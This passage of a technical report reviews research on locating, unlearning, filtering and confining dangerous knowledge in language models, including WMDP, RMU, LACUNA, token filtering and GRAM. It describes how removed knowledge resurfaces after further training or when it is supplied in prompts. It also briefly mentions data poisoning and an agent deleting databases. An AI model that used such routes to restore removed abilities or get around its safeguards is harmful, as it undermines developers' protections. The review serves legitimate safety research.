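Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example where this inference fails. They started from an existing method that selects 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an open-weight model. For each head, researchers train a probe, a simple statistical model that tries to predict from the head's output whether an answer is true. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes are the supposed location of truthfulness, and adjusting their outputs makes the model's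 answers more truthful.

Wang and Veitch tested this location by applying the same kind of nudge to 16 randomly chosen heads. They repeated this 16 times and found that it worked much worse than nudging the heads their method had selected. This may not show that the location is right, because the method calculates the nudge from the same internal numbers that it uses to select the heads, so the random heads may have received poor nudges. A fair comparison would use the best possible edit at each location.

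Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits, using a standard technique for making a model prefer some answers to others, but allowed changes only at the chosen heads. The best edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as retraining across every layer of the model, but edits to random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had an accurate probe.

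So a successful edit shows that a behaviour can be changed from one place, but the same may be true of many other places. If five heads can each switch a behaviour on or off, a developer who edits one to remove the behaviour leaves four others through which further training might restore it. A developer who monitors only the 16 heads could also miss a change in behaviour that came from somewhere else.

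The experiment covers one behaviour in one fairly small model. Truthfulness may be especially easy to influence from anywhere in the model, because it is more a tendency that affects every answer than a body of knowledge. The selected heads did have a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities the model gave to fixed multiple-choice answers, so they might be special for the model's stored knowledge, if not for the text it generates.

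### Looking facts up and reading them out

An edit can change a model's answers without removing what it knows. Hase and colleagues measured only the answers, while Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, examined whether the old knowledge remained and reached a more favourable view of localization.

Guo and colleagues divided the recall of a fact into two stages, lookup and extraction. When a model is asked which sport an athlete plays, certain MLP layers first add information about the sport to the numbers representing the athlete's name. Later components then extract the sport and put it into the form the question requires. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, so the researchers expected it to favour the extraction stage. Editing that stage would make the fact harder to retrieve without removing it from the model.

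To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to predict each athlete's sport after each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they then replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with different ones. They edited only the lookup layers in one version, and in others they edited components that causal tracing had selected, randomly chosen components, or the whole model. They allowed the same number of weights to change in most versions.

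The differences appeared when they tested the models in ways the edits hadn't prepared them for. With the same questions in multiple-choice form, the lookup edits beat the others by more than 40% at producing the new answer. Further training recovered up to 63% of the removed facts after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes in the early layers could also still identify nearly all the original sports after the causal-tracing edits.

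These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues and partly support them, since Guo and colleagues also found that editing the locations identified by causal tracing was often no better than updating the entire model. They claim that some kinds of localization are better than others. They also tested random sets of MLPs, a control that is needed given Wang and Veitch's results, and report that editing the lookup layers still worked better.

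Editing the lookup layers didn't always work better. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, for example, most versions did about equally well. With a more varied set of facts, the lookup edits held up better under rephrasing, but further training recovered almost nothing in any version, so the retraining test couldn't distinguish between them. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis. The probes worked because there were only three possible sports, and for the more varied facts the researchers had to trace paths between components instead. A developer worried about a model's ability to design an attack doesn't have a short list of right answers for training a probe.

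### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Researchers have mostly tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models without first establishing where it is stored. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that indirectly measures hazardous knowledge. They also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while ordinary text leaves them mostly unchanged. They reported that RMU lowered scores on WMDP while largely preserving general performance.

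Researchers usually evaluate unlearning with a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. Unlearning succeeds if the model answers badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. The forget set measures coverage, or whether the removal reached the dangerous material, and the retain set measures precision, or how much else was removed.

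Both tests measure only outputs, which has turned out to be a serious weakness. Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training restored knowledge or tendencies that developers had tried to remove, and another in which traces of supposedly forgotten knowledge remained inside the models. Suppressing the outputs may be enough for a developer who controls access to a model, but it is much less reassuring for an open-weight model.

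### LACUNA, a test with a known location

If unlearning often leaves knowledge behind, it may be changing the wrong weights. Nobody could check this directly, because nobody knew which weights stored the knowledge. Using a localization method to identify them would be circular, since the test would then show only whether two methods agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location first and then putting the knowledge there.

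They used two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 1,200 profiles of invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random and scattered through most of the model. They then continued training on a mixture of ordinary text, text about the invented people, and questions and answers about them. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights belonging to that person's group (a technique called gradient masking). The models' scores on general tests changed little.

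Boglioni and colleagues found that about 5% was the smallest share that worked. At 1% or 2%, neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be useful.

Three groups formed the forget set and three formed the retain set, so the knowledge to be removed was in a known 15% of the eligible weights. The researchers tested four kinds of personal detail: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each kind, they kept 200 profiles that the model had demonstrably memorised, half to forget and half to retain.

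Boglioni and colleagues used a localization score to measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that holds the forgotten data shows more sign of deliberate change than a randomly chosen weight that doesn't. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and one that always singles out the right weights scores 1.0. There are several ways to judge deliberate change, such as how far a weight moved or whether it moved back towards its value before the model learned the profiles. For each method, they used the measure that gave the highest score.

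The experiments tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and edits a few layers suggested by earlier causal tracing work. MemFlex chooses which modules to alter using gradients, which indicate how changing each weight would affect the model's answers. SimNPO trains the model away from the answers in the forget set without trying to locate where they are stored. Its training signal is strong while the model still gives an answer confidently and weakens once it doesn't.

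The fourth method, OracleGrad, was a benchmark for what perfect information could achieve. Boglioni and colleagues gave it the true location and let it change only the weights there. The method is otherwise simple and just makes the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. It plays the same role as the clairvoyant in Howard's work on valuing information.

The table gives results for the smaller model. Each percentage is the share of tokens in the model's answers that matched the true details, so a good method scores low on forgotten data and high on retained data.

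| Method | Forgotten emails | Data retained in the email test | Forgotten licence numbers | Data retained in the licence test | Localization score (emails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 64.9% | 81.7% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.915 |

Judged by its outputs, SimNPO worked almost perfectly on licence numbers. The model reproduced less than 1% of what it was supposed to forget and everything it was supposed to keep, but its localization score was 0.516, barely better than chance. For email addresses, its outputs were worse and its localization score was almost the same. Good outputs are therefore very weak evidence that a method has changed the weights that hold the knowledge.

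Changing the wrong weights can also reduce a model's general ability. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on which kind of detail it removed. OracleGrad never lowered the score by more than 1.5 points. Both methods used equally narrow forget sets, but SimNPO's effect on the model was very broad. A developer that checked only the forget and retain sets would have missed this, because the model still answered the retain set perfectly after SimNPO.

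Boglioni and colleagues then tried to make the removed details resurface. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles in both models, followed by SimNPO. Large parts of the forget set resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. The researchers take this as evidence that precise targeting leads to real erasure.

The results for phone and licence numbers don't fit that conclusion so well. SimNPO resisted recovery of these details as well as OracleGrad did, even though its localization score was near 0.5, which is chance. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after treatment with MemFlex, which also scored at chance. Evidently, removal can survive this test without knowledge of the location. But Boglioni and colleagues describe the test as straightforward, and a more determined attempt at recovery might have shown a difference between the methods. Some of the leaks also seem to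 have little to do with the method, since models treated with SimNPO and OracleGrad tended to leak the same people's details.

The comparison between SimNPO and OracleGrad also can't isolate the effect of knowing the location, because the two methods differ in their training objectives as well as in the information they are given about the weights. The gap in general knowledge is large enough that the location plausibly mattered a lot, but a cleaner test would run the same objective with and without knowledge of the location.

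Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's details at random, so no layer held much more of them than any other. Methods that choose whole layers or modules therefore had nothing to find at that level. If ordinary training concentrates facts in particular layers, such methods could do better on ordinary models than their low LACUNA scores suggest. The researchers also found that AlphaEdit and MemFlex did not pick out the right weights within the components they edited, but this is better evidence of how hard it is to find individual weights than of whether facts have natural locations.

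LACUNA therefore gives a good reason to target knowledge inside the weights, but no way to find where that knowledge is stored. OracleGrad could use the location only because the researchers had built it in, and they acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. The knowledge it targeted was also very different from the ability to find a flaw in unfamiliar software, since an email address is a short string with one correct version.

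### Skills that depend on a few attention heads

Some evidence suggests that skills have locations too. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that a model needs for one skill but not for others. They set the output of selected heads to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy fell.

Testing every head separately is slow. To choose five heads from 1,024 one at a time, checking all the candidates at each step, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues instead knocked out random groups of heads and used a technique from signal processing, compressed sensing, to work out which heads were responsible. If *y* is the list of accuracies from these trials, *Φ* a table recording which heads were out in each trial, and *x* the unknown effect of each head, then

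*y* = *Φx* + noise.

There are far fewer trials than heads, so many different values of *x* would fit the results. The method looks for a solution in which most heads have no effect, and it assumes that the effects of several heads roughly add up. With those assumptions, 100 to 400 evaluations were enough to find heads that mattered. In some cases they mattered about as much as the heads found by the slower searches, and in others somewhat less.

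The table shows how many percentage points three models lost when Bair and colleagues disabled the top five heads for each skill. The average loss on four general tests is in brackets.

| Skill | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 40.6 (1.0) | 60.5 (1.0) | 23.3 (0.2) |
| Writing code | 11.7 (0.7) | 34.9 (3.7) | 36.0 (2.2) |
| Swearing | 80.0 (0.5) | 61.2 (0.3) | 32.6 (1.4) |
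| Rhyming | 18.3 (2.7) | 27.7 (3.6) | 30.1 (2.6) |

These effects are large and quite selective, although some varied a great deal between repetitions. For example, the largest model's loss in swearing was 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2. Bair and colleagues' own figures don't consistently support their conclusion that larger models localize skills more strongly, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost much less mathematical ability than the one half its size.

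Wang and Veitch's objection is weaker here. They showed that edits in many places can produce a behaviour, whereas Bair and colleagues showed that a model does badly without certain heads and fairly well without most of the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for 35 of the roughly 41 points lost in mathematics. Earlier researchers had identified the same two heads in a detailed study of how the model does sums. One head attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Since two very different methods agree, the capability probably is located in these heads.

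When the researchers kept the mathematics heads and knocked out most of the others, the model did poorly, so the mathematics heads are necessary but not sufficient for the skill. Knocking out a skill's heads also doesn't always remove the skill. Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its coding ability without its five coding heads, losing only 12 points on one coding test and 16 on another. Its original average on the two tests must have been at least 63 points, because knocking out a different head, which several skills share, lowered the average by that much.

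Shared heads like that one are a problem for narrow removal. Bair and colleagues found a few in most of the models, usually in the first two layers. Besides its effect on code, removing the one above lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics and 38 on the general tests, and the model often repeated itself or produced nonsense. The researchers filtered such heads out of their lists of skill-specific heads. A developer could do the same, but would then have to leave in place some of the heads that the dangerous skill depends on.

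The test most relevant to restricting AI systems, in which Bair and colleagues applied their method to WMDP, was the least successful. They found only weak localization in Llama 3.1 8B. The heads for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity overlapped, and none of the methods they tried lowered scores by much.

In two smaller Llama models, removing one or two heads reduced WMDP scores almost to the level of guessing. But the same heads served all three subjects, and removing them also ruined MMLU scores. They seem to help the model answer multiple-choice questions that need knowledge, whatever the subject. Anyone who looked only at the WMDP scores would have mistaken these heads, which mostly handle the format of the test, for the location of the dangerous knowledge.

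### Skills spread across the model

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) question the assumption that a skill has its own components, because a skill may use many components and share them with other skills. They instead describe a skill as a small change spread across the whole model.

They add a correction, *BA*, to each table of weights *W* that they modify. The correction is the product of two much thinner tables. It affects all of *W* but can act in only a few independent directions (two in their main experiments). They train these corrections until the model assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers on the target task, while penalising any effect on ordinary text. The sizes of the corrections then indicate which layers contribute most to the skill.

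Fu and colleagues' method reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks, including translation and moral reasoning. The model's average score across 24 kinds of task started at 0.50 and never fell below 0.47. The largest fall was on working out which person a sentence refers to. For that task, they also tried using causal tracing to select components and then adding random noise to them. This reduced accuracy by 38 points, almost as much as their method, but the average score across the 24 kinds of task fell to 0.04. On six models with up to 9 billion parameters, their method reduced common-sense reasoning by 10 to 38 points, with almost no loss elsewhere.

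The comparison with causal tracing is somewhat unfair, because random noise is a crude way to remove anything, and Fu and colleagues explicitly train their method to protect other abilities. Still, the comparison suggests that how a developer changes a model can matter at least as much as where. Fu and colleagues also admit that other corrections might work, which fits Wang and Veitch's point that a trained change that disables a skill needn't reveal where the skill is.

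It is also unclear how completely the skills were removed. Fu and colleagues trained the model to be indifferent between right and wrong answers, then measured accuracy by whether it preferred the right ones. They didn't test whether further training would restore the skill. Given what happened to edited facts, there is a fair chance it would.

### Deleting a fact and deleting a skill

Even a perfect method for removing facts might not work for skills. A factual question, such as what someone's phone number is, has one right answer, and a developer can list every fact the model should forget. A developer can't list every use of a skill like finding flaws in software, because the skill applies even to programs nobody has written yet. It also draws on a general understanding of code that the developer wants to keep.

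This makes it hard to decide what belongs in the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Some unlearning methods did badly when the forget and retain sets contained the same type of detail, so they always used different types, such as licence numbers to forget and email addresses to keep. AlphaEdit could not separate data with a similar structure, and stronger settings damaged both sets almost equally. The dangerous and harmless uses of a dual-use skill are likely to be at least as similar as two lists of email addresses.

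Skills may also be easier to rebuild than unrelated facts. Guo and colleagues didn't count the recovery test when they changed the sport of every basketball player, because a model that relearned half the players' sports could infer the rest. Relearning some unrelated facts helps little with the others. A skill is probably more like the basketball case, since a few examples can teach a general rule and the model still has most of the abilities the rule requires.

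These results do not rule out narrow restrictions on requests, users or activities when a developer hosts its own model. They matter more for anyone who plans to publish the weights and relies on having removed one dangerous skill. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that these models store a hazardous body of knowledge in a separate location. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine what the model learns from it to chosen weights from the start than to search for that knowledge afterwards.

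## Experiments during training: filtering data and confining knowledge

Developers can avoid searching finished weights for dangerous knowledge by acting during training. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns the material, or they can confine what it learns of the material to weights set aside for later deletion if needed. Either way, they need to know which text teaches the dangerous subject, but not which weights would otherwise have stored it. Text is much easier to inspect than weights, but a training set may contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to sort them with software that makes mistakes.

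### Removing whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the text, and the others only from documents that passed a filter.

The full filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents that contain at least two of these terms go to a classifier, which labels their content as hazardous or not. This second stage should keep harmless documents that happen to use the terms, such as advice to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens. Running the filter took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

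*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier achieves only 44% precision at 98% recall, meaning that it catches nearly all the targeted material but more than half of what it flags is harmless. The paper says this led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* gives a slightly different account. In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues used the keyword list without the classifier, which removed 8.4% of documents. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They used the classifier only in the final phase, for one version of the model, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

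O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP to test how filtering had affected the models' knowledge. A model can get 46% of these questions right without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a second version of the test, where the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not quite as badly as models with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

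Filtering had little effect on the other abilities that the researchers tested. Scores for common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge hardly changed, and scores for school and college biology changed only slightly.

The filter was imprecise but did little damage, probably because wrongly removing a document is a milder error than wrongly refusing a request. A refused user gets nothing, whereas a model that misses one article on cell biology can learn the same facts from another. Low precision may therefore be much more tolerable in filtering training data than in a deployed classifier. But the test of ordinary biology left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous questions, and legitimate users would be most likely to notice a loss in those fields.

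Filtering also made the knowledge hard to put back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and those are a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous material.

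The researchers also tried to replace hazardous knowledge with false beliefs. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, then trained models on the rewritten versions. This often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

Filtering seems to be better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so a model that never saw those documents can't produce them. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering suits a developer worried about virology much better than one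 worried about an agent that deletes databases.

### Removing individual tokens

A long article on local history may contain one paragraph about a disease. Filtering by whole article means either losing the history or keeping the paragraph. Keeping it can matter because models learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

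Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered tokens instead of documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used two methods. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens in a document but never learns to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

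Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token, and they produced the first labels with an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They took one that other researchers had built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover all of a phrase like "insert the catheter". Labelling the whole training set this way would have taken far too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier, which disagreed with those labels about 11% of the time.

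Interpretability did help locate the target here, but in the data rather than the weights. It wasn't essential, since filtering worked only slightly worse when Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents and trained the token classifier on those coarser labels.

The researchers measured the effect with loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model said the cysts were a type of bacteria.

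Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, a nearby subject, and did not change scores in other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford tested removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. In this report's terms, token filtering had higher precision at the same coverage.

They then retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models, along with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, on medical text until each caught up with the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. At this size, most of the advantage over unlearning therefore came from removing tokens rather than from filtering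 in general.

Rathi and Radford also found some evidence against the worry that an ignorant model can't recognise a harmful request. They trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. They think this was easy because the model only had to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Models trained on filtered data were also worse at telling one medical subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filters out a whole field can't expect the model to refuse one part of it and discuss another.

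### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford also flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to see how much errors matter. Even a small increase over their best classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective.

Their remedy was to set the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious. This catches nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains. This broad restriction makes up for imprecise knowledge of what to target. However, the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything, and the approach depends on having enough computing power to compensate.

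Filtering is so sensitive to missed text because, if the filter misses a fifth of the dangerous documents, the model learns from that fifth as it would from any other text. A method that kept the main part of the model from learning even from the missed documents could work with much less accurate labels.

### Reserving weights for dangerous knowledge

*Gradient Routing* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for confining knowledge to chosen weights during training so that it can be deleted afterwards. LACUNA later confined knowledge in much the same way, but for a different purpose.

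Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which works as follows:

1. Before training, reserve a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject. In their largest experiment, this was 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP.
2. Sort the training data into text that is confidently labelled dangerous, text that is confidently labelled harmless, and unlabelled text, which includes everything uncertain.
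3. Train the model with a different rule for each class, as the table sets out.
4. After training, set all the reserved weights to zero.

| Class of text | Weights the model uses to process it | Weights it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled harmless | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for harmless text gives the model practice at working without the reserved weights, so deleting them does less damage.

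When the classifier misses a dangerous document, most of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved weights, even though unlabelled text can change any weight. Suppose the dangerous subject is biology. Training on the labelled articles stores some biology in the reserved weights, and the model comes to rely on those weights whenever it processes biology, labelled or not. Training makes the largest changes to the weights that most affect the model's predictions, so an unlabelled biology article mainly changes the reserved weights and makes them still more specialised. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption.

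Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. They switched off all the rules in a trained model and measured how strongly each language would change each group of weights. Spanish mainly affected the reserved weights, as they had predicted. But Spanish affected the general weights almost as strongly as English did, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish was left after deletion. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters too.

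Whatever the exact mechanism, very little knowledge of Spanish leaked. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, all 144 million tokens would have contributed to the model's Spanish ability. Leakage stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

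This advantage depends on the labels being incomplete. When the labels caught all the Spanish, filtering it out removed the model's Spanish just as well and harmed its English less. A developer with a very good classifier therefore has little reason to use the more complicated method just to remove a subject.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The errors in the Spanish experiment were artificial. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own automatic classifier, set to give each article a single topic. Many articles on other topics, such as medicine, also contain some biology, so the labels missed some of it without anyone adding errors deliberately.

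They compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well on each kind of text. A higher figure means the model lost more ability, which is desirable for biology but not for other subjects.

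| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because those models used the training time saved on biology for more text about history and culture. Selective Gradient Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, or by 5% according to another passage in the paper.

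Replacing the narrow filter with the strict one hardly changed the model's knowledge of biology but severely damaged its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. For this model, the broader restriction does not seem worth the damage. It might be a better choice if the small amount of biology left in medical articles were enough to teach something dangerous, and Shilov and colleagues point out that advanced models can learn a lot from very few examples.

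Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge. It harmed performance on neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but far more than the narrow filter did. The researchers argue that it offers the best trade-off because, at any given level of performance on the other subjects, it left the model with less knowledge of biology. They found a similar pattern when they removed military history and warfare instead.

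They also measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level:

| Method | Tokens of biology needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took about a tenth of that amount after RMU and about two-thirds after Selective Gradient Masking, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch.

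The difference between 85 and 92 million tokens is much less impressive. It is 25 training steps out of 350, and part of it may arise because Selective Gradient Masking leaves a slightly weaker model. When Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal general knowledge, their method was about as robust as the narrow filter. Its model also relearned faster at first than the narrowly filtered one, which suggests that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially. The results show that all three methods are far more robust than RMU, but they don't show that any of the three is clearly the best.

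### An off switch for trusted users

A filtered model can't help with the subject it never learned, even when people have a good reason to ask. If the dangerous knowledge is stored in reserved weights, a developer could in principle keep two versions of the model and delete those weights from only one. However, with the settings that gave the best removal, Shilov and colleagues' model was poor at biology even before deletion. An unfiltered model could have matched it with 85% less computing power. Looser settings reduced this figure to 30%, but they also made removal less complete, and the figure after deletion was 88% instead of 99%.

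Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a more ambitious attempt by the software company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. The technical paper is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small extra MLP to each layer for every dual-use subject. Text about virology, for example, trains the virology module, which the developer can later switch on or off. With four subjects, one training run produces a model that works in 16 configurations. Data filtering would require a separate training run for each.

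Anthropic describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main experiment Roland and colleagues froze them only about half the time. Letting dual-use text change the general weights makes the model better at the subject, but the model also retains more knowledge of it when the module is off. Shilov and colleagues found the same trade-off.

The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and a collection of children's stories sorted by topic. Switching off a topic worked about as well as never having trained on it. On stories about deadlines, the GRAM model with that topic off did as well as an ordinary model trained with 61% of the computing power. The figure for a filtered model was 65%. Both figures are far above zero because stories about deadlines use mostly the same language as other stories, and no method could remove that language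 without ruining the model.

In the second test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The four dual-use subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Together they made up about 1% of the data. GRAM again matched filtering, with almost no loss of general performance. Switching on several modules at once didn't make any of them worse.

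Roland and colleagues then removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering now worked badly. The filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computing power, while the GRAM model matched one trained with 60%. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

When all the labels were present, a simpler design did about as well as GRAM. In this design, the developer trains a general model without any dual-use text and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. It did worse when several adapters were switched on together, and it was no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. A developer that needs only one subject at a time and trusts its labels might reasonably choose it.

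The removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as filtered knowledge, while an unlearning method applied after training was mostly reversible. But this test used only about half a million tokens for each subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say the test represents a limited adversary, and they expect a better-equipped one to restore some of the missing knowledge even in a filtered model.

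The third test covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed more knowledge of the target subjects as the models grew. Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

### Larger models and real skills

The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced models. The trends with size are encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective in larger models, as did Roland and colleagues, and leakage fell with size in the Spanish experiment. However, only the smallest GRAM models had repeated runs, and the results at 2 and 5 billion parameters each come from a single run.

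The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might work out a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the training data. It found that the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If accidental leaks work the same way, developers of larger models would need more accurate classifiers to keep the same protection.

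Most of the evidence for reserved weights and modules also comes from loss, which is a good measure of whether a model knows how people write about a subject but is much less informative about whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. Shilov and colleagues did check that their model had become worse at biology text in general, rather than failing on a few rare words. But their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests like WMDP, let alone on practical tasks.

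Cybersecurity is probably where this matters most. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from scientific papers, and switching it off made the model worse at predicting such papers. Nobody tested whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in software, which a model could plausibly learn to do from ordinary code. Both Anthropic and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

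Roland and colleagues also don't know how fine-tuning a GRAM model into an assistant would affect the separation between its modules. It might strengthen the separation or weaken it.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with the question. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness. An agent that can search the web could look up much of what its developer removed.

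Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, because circuit breaking interferes with a model's use of hazardous text even when that text is in the prompt. But none of the models resisted an attacker who first trained them further and then supplied the abstract, so the combination gives open-weight models limited protection.

This weakness is less serious if a simple search finds the information, because the attacker could have found it without the model. The danger is greater if the attacker has the right papers but can't understand or apply them, since the filtered model keeps the general scientific ability to help with that. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the weakness, since a company that runs its own model could filter out the hazardous knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

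### Choosing the subject before training

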